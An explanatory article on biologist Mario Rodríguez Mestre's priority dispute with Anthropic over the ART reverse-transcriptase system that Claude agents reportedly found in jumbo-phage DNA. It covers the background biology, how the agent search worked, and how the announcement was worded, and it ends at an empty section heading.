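# Mario Rodríguez Mestre's dispute with Anthropic over the ART enzyme system

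## Reverse transcriptases, giant phages and repeated DNA

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found an unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the finding matched his team's work and that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. The New York Times published his objection on 27 September, and The Irish Times also ran the article as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic denies that it learned from his conversations, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of press coverage.

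The ART system is a stretch of viral DNA that contains a gene for an enzyme of the reverse transcriptase family, a second gene beside it, and a run of repeated DNA. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, and did not know at the time what it did, as Constantin reported in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026).

### DNA, RNA and reverse transcriptases

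DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, or nucleotides, written as A, C, G and T. A gene is a stretch of DNA that holds the instructions for one product, usually a protein. To make the protein, the cell first copies the gene into RNA, a similar but shorter-lived chain. A molecular machine, the ribosome, then reads the RNA three letters at a time and joins amino acids in the matching order until it reaches a three-letter stop signal. Proteins do most of the chemical work in a cell, and those that drive a particular reaction are enzymes. Some RNA, called non-coding RNA, is never translated into protein. It folds up and does a job itself, for instance as a template or a guide.

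A reverse transcriptase (RT) copies RNA into DNA, the reverse of transcription. Howard Temin and David Baltimore discovered the first RTs in 1970, in animal viruses that, like HIV, insert a DNA copy of their RNA genome into the host's chromosomes. Laboratories routinely use RTs because most methods for reading or multiplying genetic material require DNA.

Bacteria carry many kinds of reverse transcriptases (RTs). Most belong to mobile elements, stretches of DNA that spread to new places in a genome by way of an RNA copy. *De novo gene synthesis by an antiviral reverse transcriptase*, by Tang, Conte and colleagues, summarises the usual account, in which all bacterial RTs descend from one such element, the group II intron. Bacteria have since put some of these enzymes to their own use, mainly as a defence against viruses. In *Diverse Enzymatic Activities Mediate Antiviral Immunity in Prokaryotes*,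 Gao, Altae-Tran and colleagues (2020) took RTs from groups previously labelled "unknown" and put them into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. RTs from six of the groups protected it against viruses, and the protection vanished when the researchers disabled the enzyme's active site.

It is less clear why the viruses carry RTs as well. In the one well-understood case, described in 2002 by Jeff Miller's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, a virus of the bacterium *Bordetella* uses an RT to rewrite part of the gene for the protein it uses to grip its host. Some of its offspring can then attach to cells that the parent could not.

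### Retrons and DRT2

A bacterial RT often works with a partner protein and one or more non-coding RNAs, and the genes for all of them lie side by side, as Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues note in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's technical report on ART. The retron is the longest-known example.

In 1984, researchers extracting DNA and RNA from myxobacteria saw unexplained bands on a gel, as *New retron systems from environmental bacteria identify triggers of anti-phage defense* recounts. The bands were single-stranded DNA, abundant and always the same length, about 120 nucleotides. Five years later, researchers found that a reverse transcriptase, the first discovered in bacteria, was making this DNA from a short folded RNA. Over the following decades, biologists described 16 natural systems of this kind, called retrons, without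 conclusive evidence that they did anything for the cell, according to *An experimental census of retrons for DNA production and genome editing*.

Retrons kill or disable an infected cell so that its neighbours survive. The cell makes a non-coding RNA, which folds. A reverse transcriptase (RT) recognises the fold and copies part of the RNA into DNA, producing an RNA-DNA hybrid. Together, the RT and the hybrid keep a partner protein, a toxin, inactive. When a virus enters and damages or alters the hybrid's DNA, the toxin comes loose, and the cell dies or stops growing before the virus has finished multiplying.

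Retrons respond to infection in different ways. The review *Prokaryotic defense systems* describes one, Ec86, in which a viral enzyme attaches chemical tags to the retron's DNA and the partner protein responds by breaking down NAD+, a molecule the cell's metabolism depends on. In another, Ec83, infection leads to the destruction of the retron's DNA, which frees a partner protein that cuts up DNA.

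Gao and colleagues were among those who established the defensive role. They found that a retron stopped protecting *E. coli* if they disabled the RT, changed the one RNA letter to which the DNA copy attaches, or left out the partner protein. A single mismatch in the folded DNA reduced protection 100- to 1,000-fold, and a second mutation that restored the pairing also restored protection. Researchers took 36 years from the first bands to identify a function, although they had plenty of retrons to study. *Structural basis of the RNA-mediated Retron-Eco2 oligomerization* reports that retrons occur in about 11% of bacterial genomes, and Ec86 is found in a commonly used laboratory strain of *E. coli*.

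Gao and colleagues renamed the RTs from the "unknown" groups defence-associated reverse transcriptases, or DRTs, because they defend the cell. In 2020, little else was known about them. Researchers took four more years to work out the unusual mechanism of one of them, DRT2.

DRT2 consists of an RT gene and a non-coding RNA of 281 nucleotides, with no gene for a partner protein. Tang and colleagues found that the RT copies a 119-letter stretch of the RNA into DNA, then repeatedly jumps back to the start and copies it again, adding one extra letter at each join. This produces a long strand of 120-letter repeats. When a virus infects the cell, a second DNA strand forms along the first, and the cell can then copy the double-stranded DNA into RNA. Because 120 is divisible by three, the ribosome reads every repeat in the same frame, and that frame contains no stop signal. The resulting protein,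 which the researchers named Neo, for "never-ending open reading frame", stops the cell's growth.

Nobody had predicted this from the genome. Samuel Sternberg, whose laboratory at Columbia University did the work, told Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News that he would like to find similar DNA copies in human cells, with a function that "couldn't be predicted by looking at the linear sequence of the genome". A second system, DRT10, also makes repeated DNA from a non-coding RNA. *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase* connects DRT10 by descent to telomerase, the enzyme that extends the repeated ends of human chromosomes. In ART, the repeats already lie in the viral genome beside the RT gene, rather than being produced by the RT as in DRT2 and DRT10. What the RT does with them, if anything, is unknown.

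### Phages and jumbo phages

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. It injects its DNA into a cell and makes the cell produce more phages, as the Innovative Genomics Institute's *huge phages are everywhere* explains. The great majority of phages that laboratories have studied have genomes of a few tens of thousands of DNA letters, while a jumbo phage's genome has more than 200,000.

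Jumbo phages went largely unnoticed because researchers commonly separate phages from bacteria using filters with pores 100 or 200 nanometres wide, which can hold back the largest phages along with the bacteria. By 2017, researchers had published genomes longer than 200,000 letters for only 93 isolated phages. Metagenomics avoids this problem because researchers sequence all the DNA in a sample of soil, water or gut contents, without growing or filtering out any particular organism, and then assemble genomes from the fragments by computer. Jill Banfield's group at the Innovative Genomics Institute found hundreds of huge phages this way, some with their own CRISPR systems.

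A phage with that much DNA has room for many genes beyond those it needs to copy and package itself. Biologists do not yet know what most of them do, which makes these phages a good place to look for unknown enzymes. Before Anthropic's announcement, Mestre's group was already studying jumbo-phage RTs, which it called Jumbotrons.

### Genome mining

Genome mining is the use of computers to search DNA databases for unknown genes and systems. It relies heavily on which genes are next to each other. Gene order changes as bacteria and phages evolve, so two genes that stay side by side in many distantly related genomes probably work together. If one of them is an RT gene, the other is a candidate partner gene. Defence genes also tend to cluster in bacterial genomes, so an unfamiliar gene that is often found among known defence genes probably has a defence role too.

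The search by Gao and colleagues shows the procedure at full scale:

1. They started from all the bacterial and archaeal genomes in the public database GenBank in November 2018, which encode 620 million proteins.
2. They collected every gene within 10,000 letters or ten genes of a known defence system, about 8.7 million in all, and boiled these down to some 600,000 representatives.
3. Most of these were bystanders. To weed them out, the researchers looked up the relatives of each gene throughout the database and checked how often those also sat near defence genes. That left 7,472 candidates.
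4. They put 48 candidate systems into *E. coli* and exposed the bacteria to phages. 29 gave protection.

The 60% success rate is high enough to make a gene's neighbourhood good evidence of its general function. The failures are harder to interpret, because systems from bacteria outside *E. coli*'s family did little or nothing, and they may only have needed the right host.

The method is still in use. Duerkop (2026), in *Small serine recombinases are markers for antiphage defense system discovery*, searched near the gene for one kind of DNA-rearranging enzyme and found known and previously unknown defence systems beside it in many groups of bacteria. Mestre's earlier work on retrons was also genome mining.

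Systematic surveys use a program to sort genes by features chosen in advance. Yoon and colleagues point out that they miss anything odd outside those features, which is why even these surveys end with an expert reading through sequences. The databases double every four years, faster than the number of experts grows. Anthropic argues that Claude can do some of this reading.

### Repeat arrays and the history of CRISPR

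A repeat array is a stretch of DNA in which similar units follow one another. Many repeats have no function. The enzymes that copy DNA sometimes slip and copy a few letters twice, and an existing repeat makes further slips more likely. An array deserves more attention if it appears beside the same genes in many genomes. Anthropic reported this pattern for ART, whose array consists of units of about 200 nucleotides.

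The announcement compared ART with CRISPR, the best-known repeat array in biology. The history of CRISPR is well documented, and it unfolded slowly.

In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino, Atsuo Nakata and colleagues at Osaka University were sequencing an unrelated gene in *E. coli* when they found five nearly identical sequences of 29 letters, separated by 32-letter stretches of other DNA. They wrote that they did not know the pattern's significance. In the early 1990s Francisco Mojica, in Spain, found similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe, and then in one species after another. In 2002 Ruud Jansen and colleagues in the Netherlands reported that a particular set of genes always sat next to the repeats. They called these the *cas* genes, for "CRISPR-associated", but biologists still did not know what the system did.

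In 2005, three groups, led by Mojica, Christine Pourcel and Alexander Bolotin, independently noticed that some spacers, the stretches of DNA between the repeats, matched the DNA of phages and other genetic parasites. Most spacers had no match because the databases held few phage genomes. The matches were the first real clue that bacteria store pieces of past invaders, but they could not show that the stored pieces protect the bacteria.

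Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and colleagues at the food-ingredients company Danisco provided that proof in 2007. They exposed a yogurt bacterium to phages and found that the survivors had gained new spacers copied from those phages. Inserting a matching spacer made the bacteria resistant, and deleting it removed the resistance.

In 2012, Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues showed in the test tube that one Cas protein, Cas9, cuts DNA wherever a suitable guide RNA directs it, and that researchers can design that guide. Virginijus Šikšnys's group in Vilnius independently reached a similar result. People usually date CRISPR gene editing to 2012, though the laboratories of Feng Zhang and George Church reported the first edits in human cells in January 2013.

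CRISPR research took 18 years to get from the discovery of the repeats to a good guess at their function, 20 to a demonstrated function and 25 to a tool. Sequencing and gene synthesis are far cheaper now, so nobody would expect ART to take as long, but the same stages are a fair measure of how far a discovery has come. When Anthropic announced ART, it had an array, a partner gene and evidence that the array produces a set of short RNAs, but, as Constantin reported, it had not shown that the enzyme is active. CRISPR research was at roughly that stage in 2002. ART resembles CRISPR only in layout, because it has no *cas* genes.

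### Terms from AI

Claude is a large language model, a program that learned to produce text, including working computer code, from a very large body of text. This text, which it learned from before its release, is its training data. An agent is a copy of such a model that receives a goal and tools, such as a DNA database and programs to search it, and works through many steps by itself. A session log records what one search agent read, wrote and ran; Anthropic's report calls it a "session transcript". A user conversation is what a customer typed to Claude and what Claude answered; Anthropic's statement uses the confusingly similar term "user transcript". Mestre's exchanges with Claude were user conversations. The search that found ART left session logs, which record what the agents looked at but not what the model had learned beforehand.

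## 2020 to mid-2026: what Mestre's group and others already knew

### Mestre's papers on bacterial RTs

Mestre had been classifying bacterial RTs for at least six years when Anthropic made its announcement. He wrote his two main papers on them with Nicolás Toro's group in Granada, which specialises in these enzymes, and published both in Nucleic Acids Research.

The first paper, by Mestre, González-Delgado and colleagues, is *Systematic prediction of genes functionally associated with bacterial retrons and classification of the encoded tripartite systems* (2020). At the time, biologists described a retron as an RT gene with a non-coding RNA next to it. About a third of known retrons also had another gene nearby, whose role was unclear. Mestre and his co-authors took a large set of RT sequences, chosen to represent the full range in bacteria and archaea, and wrote a program to find genes that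 occur specifically beside retron RTs. They found that retrons generally have a third part, either a separate partner gene or an extra section fused to the RT, and used it to sort retrons into 13 types.

The laboratory tests by Gao and colleagues fit this, since all four of their retrons needed a partner protein.

ART has a similar three-part layout, so someone who had spent 2020 looking for such combinations would probably recognise it in a jumbo phage. This makes Mestre's later account more plausible, but it does not show what he saw or when.

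The second paper is *UG/Abi: a highly diverse family of prokaryotic reverse transcriptases associated with defense functions* (2022), by Mestre, Gao, Shah and colleagues. UG stands for "unknown group" and Abi for "abortive infection", the kind of defence that retrons also provide. In their 2020 screen, Gao and colleagues tested a few of the 16 unknown groups then recognised, and these already varied a good deal. Three of the RTs seemed to work alone, and two others protected the cell only as a pair. A sixth had an extra enzyme section attached, and disabling that section ended the protection.

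Mestre and his co-authors extended the combined UG and Abi family to 42 groups. They predicted that most of these work with another gene or an attached section, and used these predictions to divide the family into three classes. They also showed in the laboratory that four new groups protect bacteria against phages. They found one of the systems in the genomes of phages from the human gut, so Mestre had published on RTs carried by phages by 2022.

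Neither paper's abstract mentions jumbo phages or repeat arrays. ART's RT could still be among the sequences in the 42 groups, and a direct comparison would show whether it is.

Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute co-authored the 2022 paper, so he knew Mestre's published work on RTs, but he may not have known about the unpublished jumbotrons. He later reviewed Anthropic's pre-print and called the finding "genuinely intriguing", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

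### Earlier sightings of the RT

Anthropic's announcement credits "previous studies", not Claude, with identifying the RT, which comes from a jumbo phage. It says Claude was apparently the first to notice the array and the partner gene. *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (Manney, 2026) quotes the passage, which does not name the studies.

Yoon and colleagues nevertheless call ART a "novel family" of jumbo-phage RTs. The two statements are compatible, because a survey can list an RT among thousands of others without anyone noticing that it has close relatives or that they all have the same neighboring elements.

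RTs are easy to list because they share features that a program can search for, such as a short run of amino acids in the active site that varies little between RTs. *Identification and classification of reverse transcriptases in bacterial genomes and metagenomes* describes one such program, myRT, which Sharifi and Ye built and ran on bacterial genomes and metagenomes. It assigns each RT to a class, such as the retrons or the Abi systems, and shows which recognisable protein sections the neighbouring genes encode.

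A program like this would probably detect the RT in the genome of a phage with ART. The rest of the system would be much harder to spot, because the array encodes no protein and a partner gene of unknown function may not resemble anything in the reference collections.

Gao and colleagues also compared genes only by their amino-acid sequences, so their search had the same limitation. They searched only bacterial and archaeal genomes, which leaves out any phage that has not inserted itself into its host's DNA. By sequencing the RNA in infected cells, they found the non-coding RNA of one defence system, DRT type 3, but they missed that of DRT2, which they listed as a gene that works alone.

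So it is unsurprising that published surveys could include the RT without describing the array. But that omission is weak evidence of what individual researchers had noticed. The databases Claude searched already held the DNA of all three parts, and anyone who opened one of these genomes and read the sequence beside the RT gene could have seen the repeats.

According to Bot Mutiny, which cites TechCrunch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also acknowledged that a team at Stanford had earlier found a system "in some ways similar to the one Claude found". Bot Mutiny does not name the system or list its parts, so it is unclear how much this precedent matters. The layout of ART would be much less novel if the Stanford team had found an RT gene beside a repeat array, but the resemblance would be looser if it had found an RT that produces repeated DNA, as DRT2 does.

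### The jumbotrons

Everything public about the jumbotrons comes from what Mestre told journalists after the announcement. According to Bot Mutiny, he told The New York Times that he first came across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022. His team nicknamed them "jumbotrons", presumably a blend of "jumbo" and "retron", and has not published its findings. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, also based on the Times article, reports him as saying that the team spent four years on the ART system and related molecules.

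Mestre gave a later date for the repeats, telling the Times, "We were aware of these repeats more than one year ago". The article appeared on 27 September 2026, which puts the date he gave in September 2025 at the latest. If he is right, his team knew about the repeats at least several months before Anthropic formed its biology research group in the spring of 2026.

It makes sense that the repeats were found later, because searches based on protein sequences turn up an RT first, and researchers usually have to look at the surrounding DNA or RNA to find anything non-coding. But this is weak evidence for the dates.

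Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) summarises a broader claim that Mestre made to CNN. He said that his unpublished doctoral work, including dissertation drafts, describes the same viral signatures, and that "it is essentially the same finding". He kept these drafts on a private Claude account, so he suspects that they may have played a part. Taken at face value, "the same finding" includes the partner gene, but in these accounts Mestre does not mention that gene separately or say when the team noticed it.

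Some Spanish-language coverage blurred the dates. Martínez Ron (2026), in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*, reports Mestre's claim that he described the system in 2022. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) likewise refers to researchers who say they have studied "the same structures" since 2022. Read literally, both would mean that the array and the partner gene were also known in 2022. Mestre made a narrower claim to the Times, that he came across the enzymes in 2022 and knew about the repeats by some point in 2025. "Described" also suggests a publication, but Anadolu Ajansı confirms that the team had not published its results. The UG/Abi paper was published in 2022, but neither Anadolu nor Bot Mutiny connects it with the jumbotrons.

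There is some independent evidence that Mestre was working in the right area. In late 2025, he described himself on Bluesky as a doctoral student at the University of Copenhagen with an interest in mobile genetic elements, CRISPR and defence systems. He added that "RT" stood for reverse transcriptase. He had also reposted the announcement of the paper linking DRT10 to telomerase. None of this mentions jumbo-phage enzymes or repeats.

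A thesis record, conference talk, poster or preprint could settle the dates, but Bot Mutiny and Anadolu Ajansı cite none. Mestre's dissertation drafts might too, if he released them with a reliable record of when he wrote them. Recul points out that outsiders cannot yet compare his evidence with Anthropic's.

Mestre's claim about 2022 is easy to accept because he was surveying RTs at the time and Anthropic agrees that others had already identified this one. His claim about the repeats matters more, but the evidence for it is mostly his own statement.

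Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, gave Mestre some support. "Many of us know about these systems", he told the Times, according to Bot Mutiny. Shipman is well placed to judge because his laboratory works on retrons and carried out the experimental census of them. But his remark gives no date, and "these systems" could mean RTs in jumbo phages, which Anthropic does not claim as new, or the RT together with its array and partner gene. Only the second meaning would contradict Anthropic's account of what Claude was first to notice.

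Shipman's laboratory is also linked to Mestre's earlier work through Alejandro González-Delgado, who co-authored both of Mestre's papers and the retron census. Shipman may have learned about the systems independently or through contacts like this one. Either way, the remark suggests that knowledge of them had spread beyond Copenhagen.

Anthropic says it knows of no earlier publication that describes the ART system, and Mestre's team says it has not published one. The table shows the dates for each part.

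| Part of ART | Earliest public description | Earliest date Mestre has claimed |
|---|---|---|
| RT | Before 23 September 2026, in earlier studies that Anthropic acknowledges; date not given | 2022 |
| Partner gene | 23 September 2026, in the announcement by Anthropic | No separate date; implied by "essentially the same finding" |
| Repeat array | 23 September 2026, in the announcement by Anthropic | September 2025 or earlier |

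## 23 September 2026: what Anthropic reported and how the search worked

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic published an announcement about ART for general readers and the technical report by Yoon and colleagues, which had not been peer reviewed. Both came from a life sciences group the company had formed that spring. The group's own laboratory, in the San Francisco Bay Area, works only at the two lowest biosafety levels and with no pathogens that infect people, according to Recul. In the announcement, Anthropic describes a single team that does everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments.

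The technical report's six authors all work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that Claude can do biology. Research & Development World reports that in April the company paid about $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, an eight-person start-up that builds AI tools for planning drug development. It also names Eric Kauderer-Abrams, one of the six, as a leader of Anthropic's life sciences work.

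Agents had already taken over parts of software engineering and data analysis. Yoon and colleagues wanted to know whether they could also take over genome mining, which involves repeatedly collecting, sorting and investigating sequences. They also asked whether a model that reads the data would notice oddities that nobody had told it to look for. They tested this on RTs because these enzymes are widespread and useful in biotechnology, and because the DNA beside their genes is a promising place to look for something new.

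### The search

Constantin reported that the team gave Claude one research brief, to find new RT systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Each cluster groups similar protein sequences into one entry, so the database represents many more than 1.9 billion individual proteins. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, similarly describes the prompt as a request for new RTs that deserved attention.

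In both descriptions, the brief names a family of enzymes and a place to look, but not repeat arrays or jumbo phages. The exact wording matters because a prompt that told the agents to watch for repeats would make the find much less surprising.

The agents ran on Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, through Claude Code, the company's tool for letting Claude write and run programs. Yoon and colleagues placed them in what they call an autonomous harness, which is software around a model that starts agents, gives them tools and passes results between them. For each task, one agent planned and did the work and another reviewed it. Agents could also open new tasks based on their results.

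A reviewing agent can catch a bug or an unsupported conclusion. It is less useful against errors that come from the model itself, because both agents are copies of that model and probably share its weaknesses.

The search narrowed the database in three steps:

1. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of RTs, or roughly one in every 9,500 clusters in the database.
2. They scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes.
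3. They wrote 19 reports for people to review.

Anthropic gave the public rounder figures, and most of the press used those. For example, *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), an Anadolu Agency story in The Express Tribune, gives 3,500 candidates and 20 finalists. The table compares the technical report's figures, as Constantin gives them, with those in Recul, 张 and The Express Tribune.

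| | Technical report | Press coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 949 | About 950 agents |
| Running time | 21.5 hours | 21 hours |
| Text processed | 215.6 million tokens | About 210 million tokens |
| RTs collected | About 200,000 clusters | "Nearly" or "more than" 200,000 RTs |
| Candidates | 3,564 families of partner genes | 3,500 systems |
| Written reports | 19 | 20 |

The numbers hardly differ, but "3,500 candidate systems" sounds like more than the agents had at that stage. A candidate partner family is a group of similar genes found near RTs, and many such genes are there by chance. Gao and colleagues discarded nearly all of their initial genes for this reason.

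The figure of 950 agents counts sessions. Agents opened new sessions throughout the 21-hour search, about 44 an hour on average, so the 950 were not all working for the full 21 hours.

A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, often a short word or part of a longer one. The agents processed 215.6 million tokens over 949 sessions, an average of about 227,000 per session. That would be around 170,000 words of English prose, the length of a long novel, though much of the material would have been code, program output and sequence data.

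The same total comes to only about 1,080 tokens for each of the 200,000 RT clusters, and a token typically covers only a few letters of DNA. At two to four letters per token, reading 10,000 letters around one RT from each cluster would take between 500 million and a billion tokens, or two to five times what the whole search used. So the agents can have read raw DNA for only a small share of the RTs. They must have relied on ordinary programs for the rest, much as a human genome miner would, and whether they found ART depended on which stretches they chose to read.

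The search ended with about one report for every 10,000 RTs and one for every 188 partner families, few enough for a biologist to read. According to 张, Anthropic expects that the method, if it scales, could reduce weeks or months of expert analysis to hours.

How much time the search saves depends on how many of its reports are good. Gao and colleagues reported how many of the systems they tested gave protection, so readers could judge their procedure. Anthropic announced one system from its 19 reports. That one result shows that agents can find something interesting, but a biologist deciding whether to use the method would want to know about the other 18.

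### How an agent found the repeats

The discovery of ART came from what Constantin calls a side path. An agent was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual RT in a phage genome when it found the array. Recul quotes the agent calling the neighbouring DNA "spectacular" and noting that the repeats were visible "by eye". The agent then counted the repeats, compared the system with known ones and searched the literature before filing its report.

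The language model received the DNA as a string of letters. "By eye" means that it recognised the repetition in that string without first running a program to find repeats.

Biologists have had repeat-finding programs since the 1990s, and a general-purpose one would easily find a 200-letter repeat. The hard part was having a reason to run it on that piece of DNA. Programs written to find CRISPR arrays would be less help, because they usually look for repeats of a few dozen letters. This is a good example of the limitation that Yoon and colleagues see in systematic surveys. Now that people know to look, they can search for more systems like ART more cheaply by running an ordinary repeat-finder on the DNA beside every RT in the database, without a language model.

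ART arrays contain 3 to 21 repeats, in units of about 200 nucleotides, so an array is about 600 to 4,200 nucleotides long, at most about 2% of a jumbo phage's genome. Constantin describes the repeat itself as short, and Anthropic describes the repeats as evenly spaced. The most likely reading is that each unit combines a short constant sequence with a longer variable one, which would also explain why the array produces distinct RNAs.

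ART's units are more than three times as long as those of the CRISPR array that Ishino's group found in *E. coli*. They are closer in size to the non-coding RNA of DRT2, which serves as a template for the RT. ART's units could also be templates for the RT and have little in common with CRISPR guides.

Yoon and colleagues base their account of the find on the session logs, which preserve the order of events. If a program had flagged the array before the agent commented on it, the program's output would appear earlier in the log. According to the researchers, the logs show that Claude identified the ART family by examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats.

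The agent's remark is weaker evidence, because language models often explain their answers in plausible ways that do not match the computation that produced them. A model could write "by eye" simply because biologists use the phrase.

The literature search is the basis for treating the array as new, but it covers only published work. An agent could have searched perfectly and still not found the jumbotrons.

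### Signals inside the model

Anthropic can check the agent's remark by examining the model while it reads, which would be impossible with a human scientist. Yoon and colleagues report that they could attribute the recognition of the repeats to specific internal signals in Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it recalculates at each layer. Researchers with access to the model can record these numbers and look for a pattern that goes with one kind of input. A signal for repeated DNA should stay low while the model reads the first unit of an array and rise when the second unit starts to match it. It should also stay low if the researchers shuffle the letters to remove the repeats.

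Recordings like these can only show that a signal accompanies the repeats. The signal might play no part in what the model writes. Researchers usually test this by suppressing the signal to see whether the model stops mentioning repeats, or by strengthening it while the model processes ordinary DNA to see whether the model reports repeats that are not there. "Attributable" is a causal claim, so it needs evidence from such interventions as well as recordings.

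The claim is plausible in any case. Language models are good at spotting repetition, and in 2022 Anthropic researchers described one mechanism for it, called induction heads. These components find an earlier occurrence of the current token and use what followed it to predict the next one. They work on almost any repeated sequence, including random ones. The units of an ART array are similar but not identical, so recognising them requires looser matching, which a large model trained on biology should be able to do.

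This is some of the better evidence that the agent could have found the array without help. A model that can detect repeated DNA in general does not need anyone's notes on jumbo-phage enzymes to find this repeat.

But genomes are full of repeats, most of them uninteresting. Besides noticing this one, the agent had to choose to open this stretch of DNA and then decide that an array beside an RT was worth reporting. A signal that responds to repeats doesn't explain either choice. General knowledge of CRISPR and retrons would be enough to explain why the agent found the array exciting, and I would not expect this kind of measurement to distinguish general knowledge from more specific knowledge.

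 Outside researchers cannot repeat the measurements either, because Anthropic does not release the internals of its models.

### The laboratory results

Human scientists did all the laboratory work. Their main result is that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs, so it is more than inert repeated DNA.

Constantin reported that, in data other researchers had already published, the array's RNAs made up as much as 8% of a *Staphylococcus* phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Even an array with 21 units would occupy only about 2% of a genome of 200,000 letters, so 8% is about four times what it would produce if the phage made RNA evenly from its whole genome. The difference would be greater with a shorter array or a larger genome.

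Abundance alone does not show that an RNA has a function, because short, tightly folded RNAs tend to survive longer in the cell than others and can build up for that reason. Still, a phage has limited time and material to multiply, so it would be surprising if it made this much RNA that did nothing.

Yoon and colleagues also report that the RNAs appear as discrete units. In CRISPR, the cell copies the array into one long RNA, which enzymes then cut into separate guides. ART may work similarly, but it has no *cas* genes, so another protein would have to do the cutting. Alternatively, each unit could have its own start signal.

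From these results, the researchers suggest that ART is an RT system "directed by a repertoire of distinct RNAs". There is good evidence for the distinct RNAs. The word "directed" is a hypothesis, because the team has not yet shown that the RT is active or that it works on these RNAs at all. At least three possibilities remain:

- The RNAs could be guides that lead the RT or its partner protein to a matching target, as in CRISPR.
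- They could be templates that the RT copies into DNA, as in retrons and DRT2.
- They could be decoys that interfere with the host's defences. Some phages already make small RNAs that jam CRISPR in this way.

Some of the tests are routine. Researchers could purify the RT, mix it with the RNAs and see whether it makes DNA. They could also disable its active site, as Gao and colleagues did with their defence systems, or delete the array from a phage and see whether the phage still multiplies normally. According to 张, Anthropic says that any use as a tool depends on finding out what the short RNAs target, what the partner protein does and how the system is regulated.

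### What Claude did and what people did

The technical report describes two phases of analysis. In the first, agents searched for 21.5 hours and produced written reports without human intervention. In the second, the authors directed further analysis of ART. People also directed the laboratory work.

According to Recul, Anthropic says its staff only wrote the prompt and did the experiments afterwards, while the agents themselves decided which candidates to pursue. That describes the search fairly, but it leaves out the analysis that the authors directed afterwards. People also chose the enzyme family and the database, built the harness and reviewed the reports.

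Matthew Durrant and Nicholas Perry, the two corresponding authors, knew what to look for in those reports. They had earlier helped discover bridge RNAs, which guide an enzyme that inserts, removes and flips pieces of DNA. Researchers with that background would quickly see the appeal of an enzyme beside an array of RNAs. The logs can show that an agent found the array by itself, but people decided to spend laboratory time on it.

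### The wording of the announcement

The announcement makes several claims about ART, and the evidence for them varies.

Anthropic credits the RT to previous studies, so its only claim to novelty is that Claude "appears to be the first to notice" the array and the partner gene, a passage that Manney quotes. "Appears" is an appropriate hedge because the conclusion rests on the published literature. The headline, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, has no hedge, and someone who read only the headline could easily think the enzyme was new too.

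Anthropic also wrote that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The session logs support this for the search itself. The same announcement describes the company's new way of doing biology as one in which "agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process". Both descriptions can be accurate if the first concerns the search and the second the research programme as a whole, but the announcement does little to make that distinction.

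The comparison with CRISPR accurately describes the layout, but Anthropic went further. It wrote that ART's characteristics have only been found together in a handful of other systems, all of them "programmable" and able to cut, copy or paste DNA. Researchers can redirect a programmable system by changing its RNA. If Anthropic is right about the other systems, there is some reason to hope that ART is programmable too.

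That inference rests on only a handful of cases, and the result depends on which features one counts. Retrons and DRT2 also combine an RT with a non-coding RNA, and neither naturally uses its RNA to find a target. They are at least as similar to ART as CRISPR systems are, since CRISPR systems generally lack an RT.

The announcement opens with three curiosities that became important tools: restriction enzymes, CRISPR, and the heat-resistant enzyme from a Yellowstone hot spring that made PCR possible. These examples show why oddities are worth investigating, but they are poor evidence about ART's prospects because Anthropic chose them for their success, and retrons are a less encouraging precedent.

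Amodei called ART a "Claude-led discovery" and suggested that it might provide a new method of gene editing, according to Recul. "Claude-led" allows for more human contribution than "autonomously discovered". His suggestion about gene editing goes beyond the laboratory results, which do not yet show that the RT works.

News organisations divided the credit differently. Reuters was cautious in a story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026). SEJ's *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It’s Made Its First Discovery* (2026), an entry in a journalists' news digest, credits the AI in its headline, but the sentence below says that biologists at Anthropic "had used artificial intelligence" to identify the genes. 张's headline says that AI agents discovered the system autonomously.

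Anthropic last modified its announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), on 28 October but kept the main wording. The announcement still says that Claude discovered the system with only high-level direction, and its one-line summary also says that the system's function is still unknown.

Feng Zhang, the CRISPR pioneer who reviewed the work, called the finding "genuinely intriguing". He also considered it, in 张's paraphrase, an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery, and thought RNA repeat arrays linked to RTs deserved closer study.

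Zhang knows this area of biology unusually well, having co-authored *Phage-triggered reverse transcription assembles a toxic repetitive gene from a non-coding RNA* (Wilkinson, Li and colleagues, 2024). The paper explains how DRT2 builds its repeated gene, a mechanism that Tang and colleagues also described. Wilkinson and colleagues found that joining the copies creates both the gene's reading frame and its promoter, the signal for the cell to start making RNA from it. Zhang therefore had good reason to take an RT with a repeat array seriously before anyone knew its function. His published remarks are about how interesting the system is and do not address whether other biologists had already seen it.

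## 27 September to 8 October 2026: Mestre's claim and Anthropic's answer

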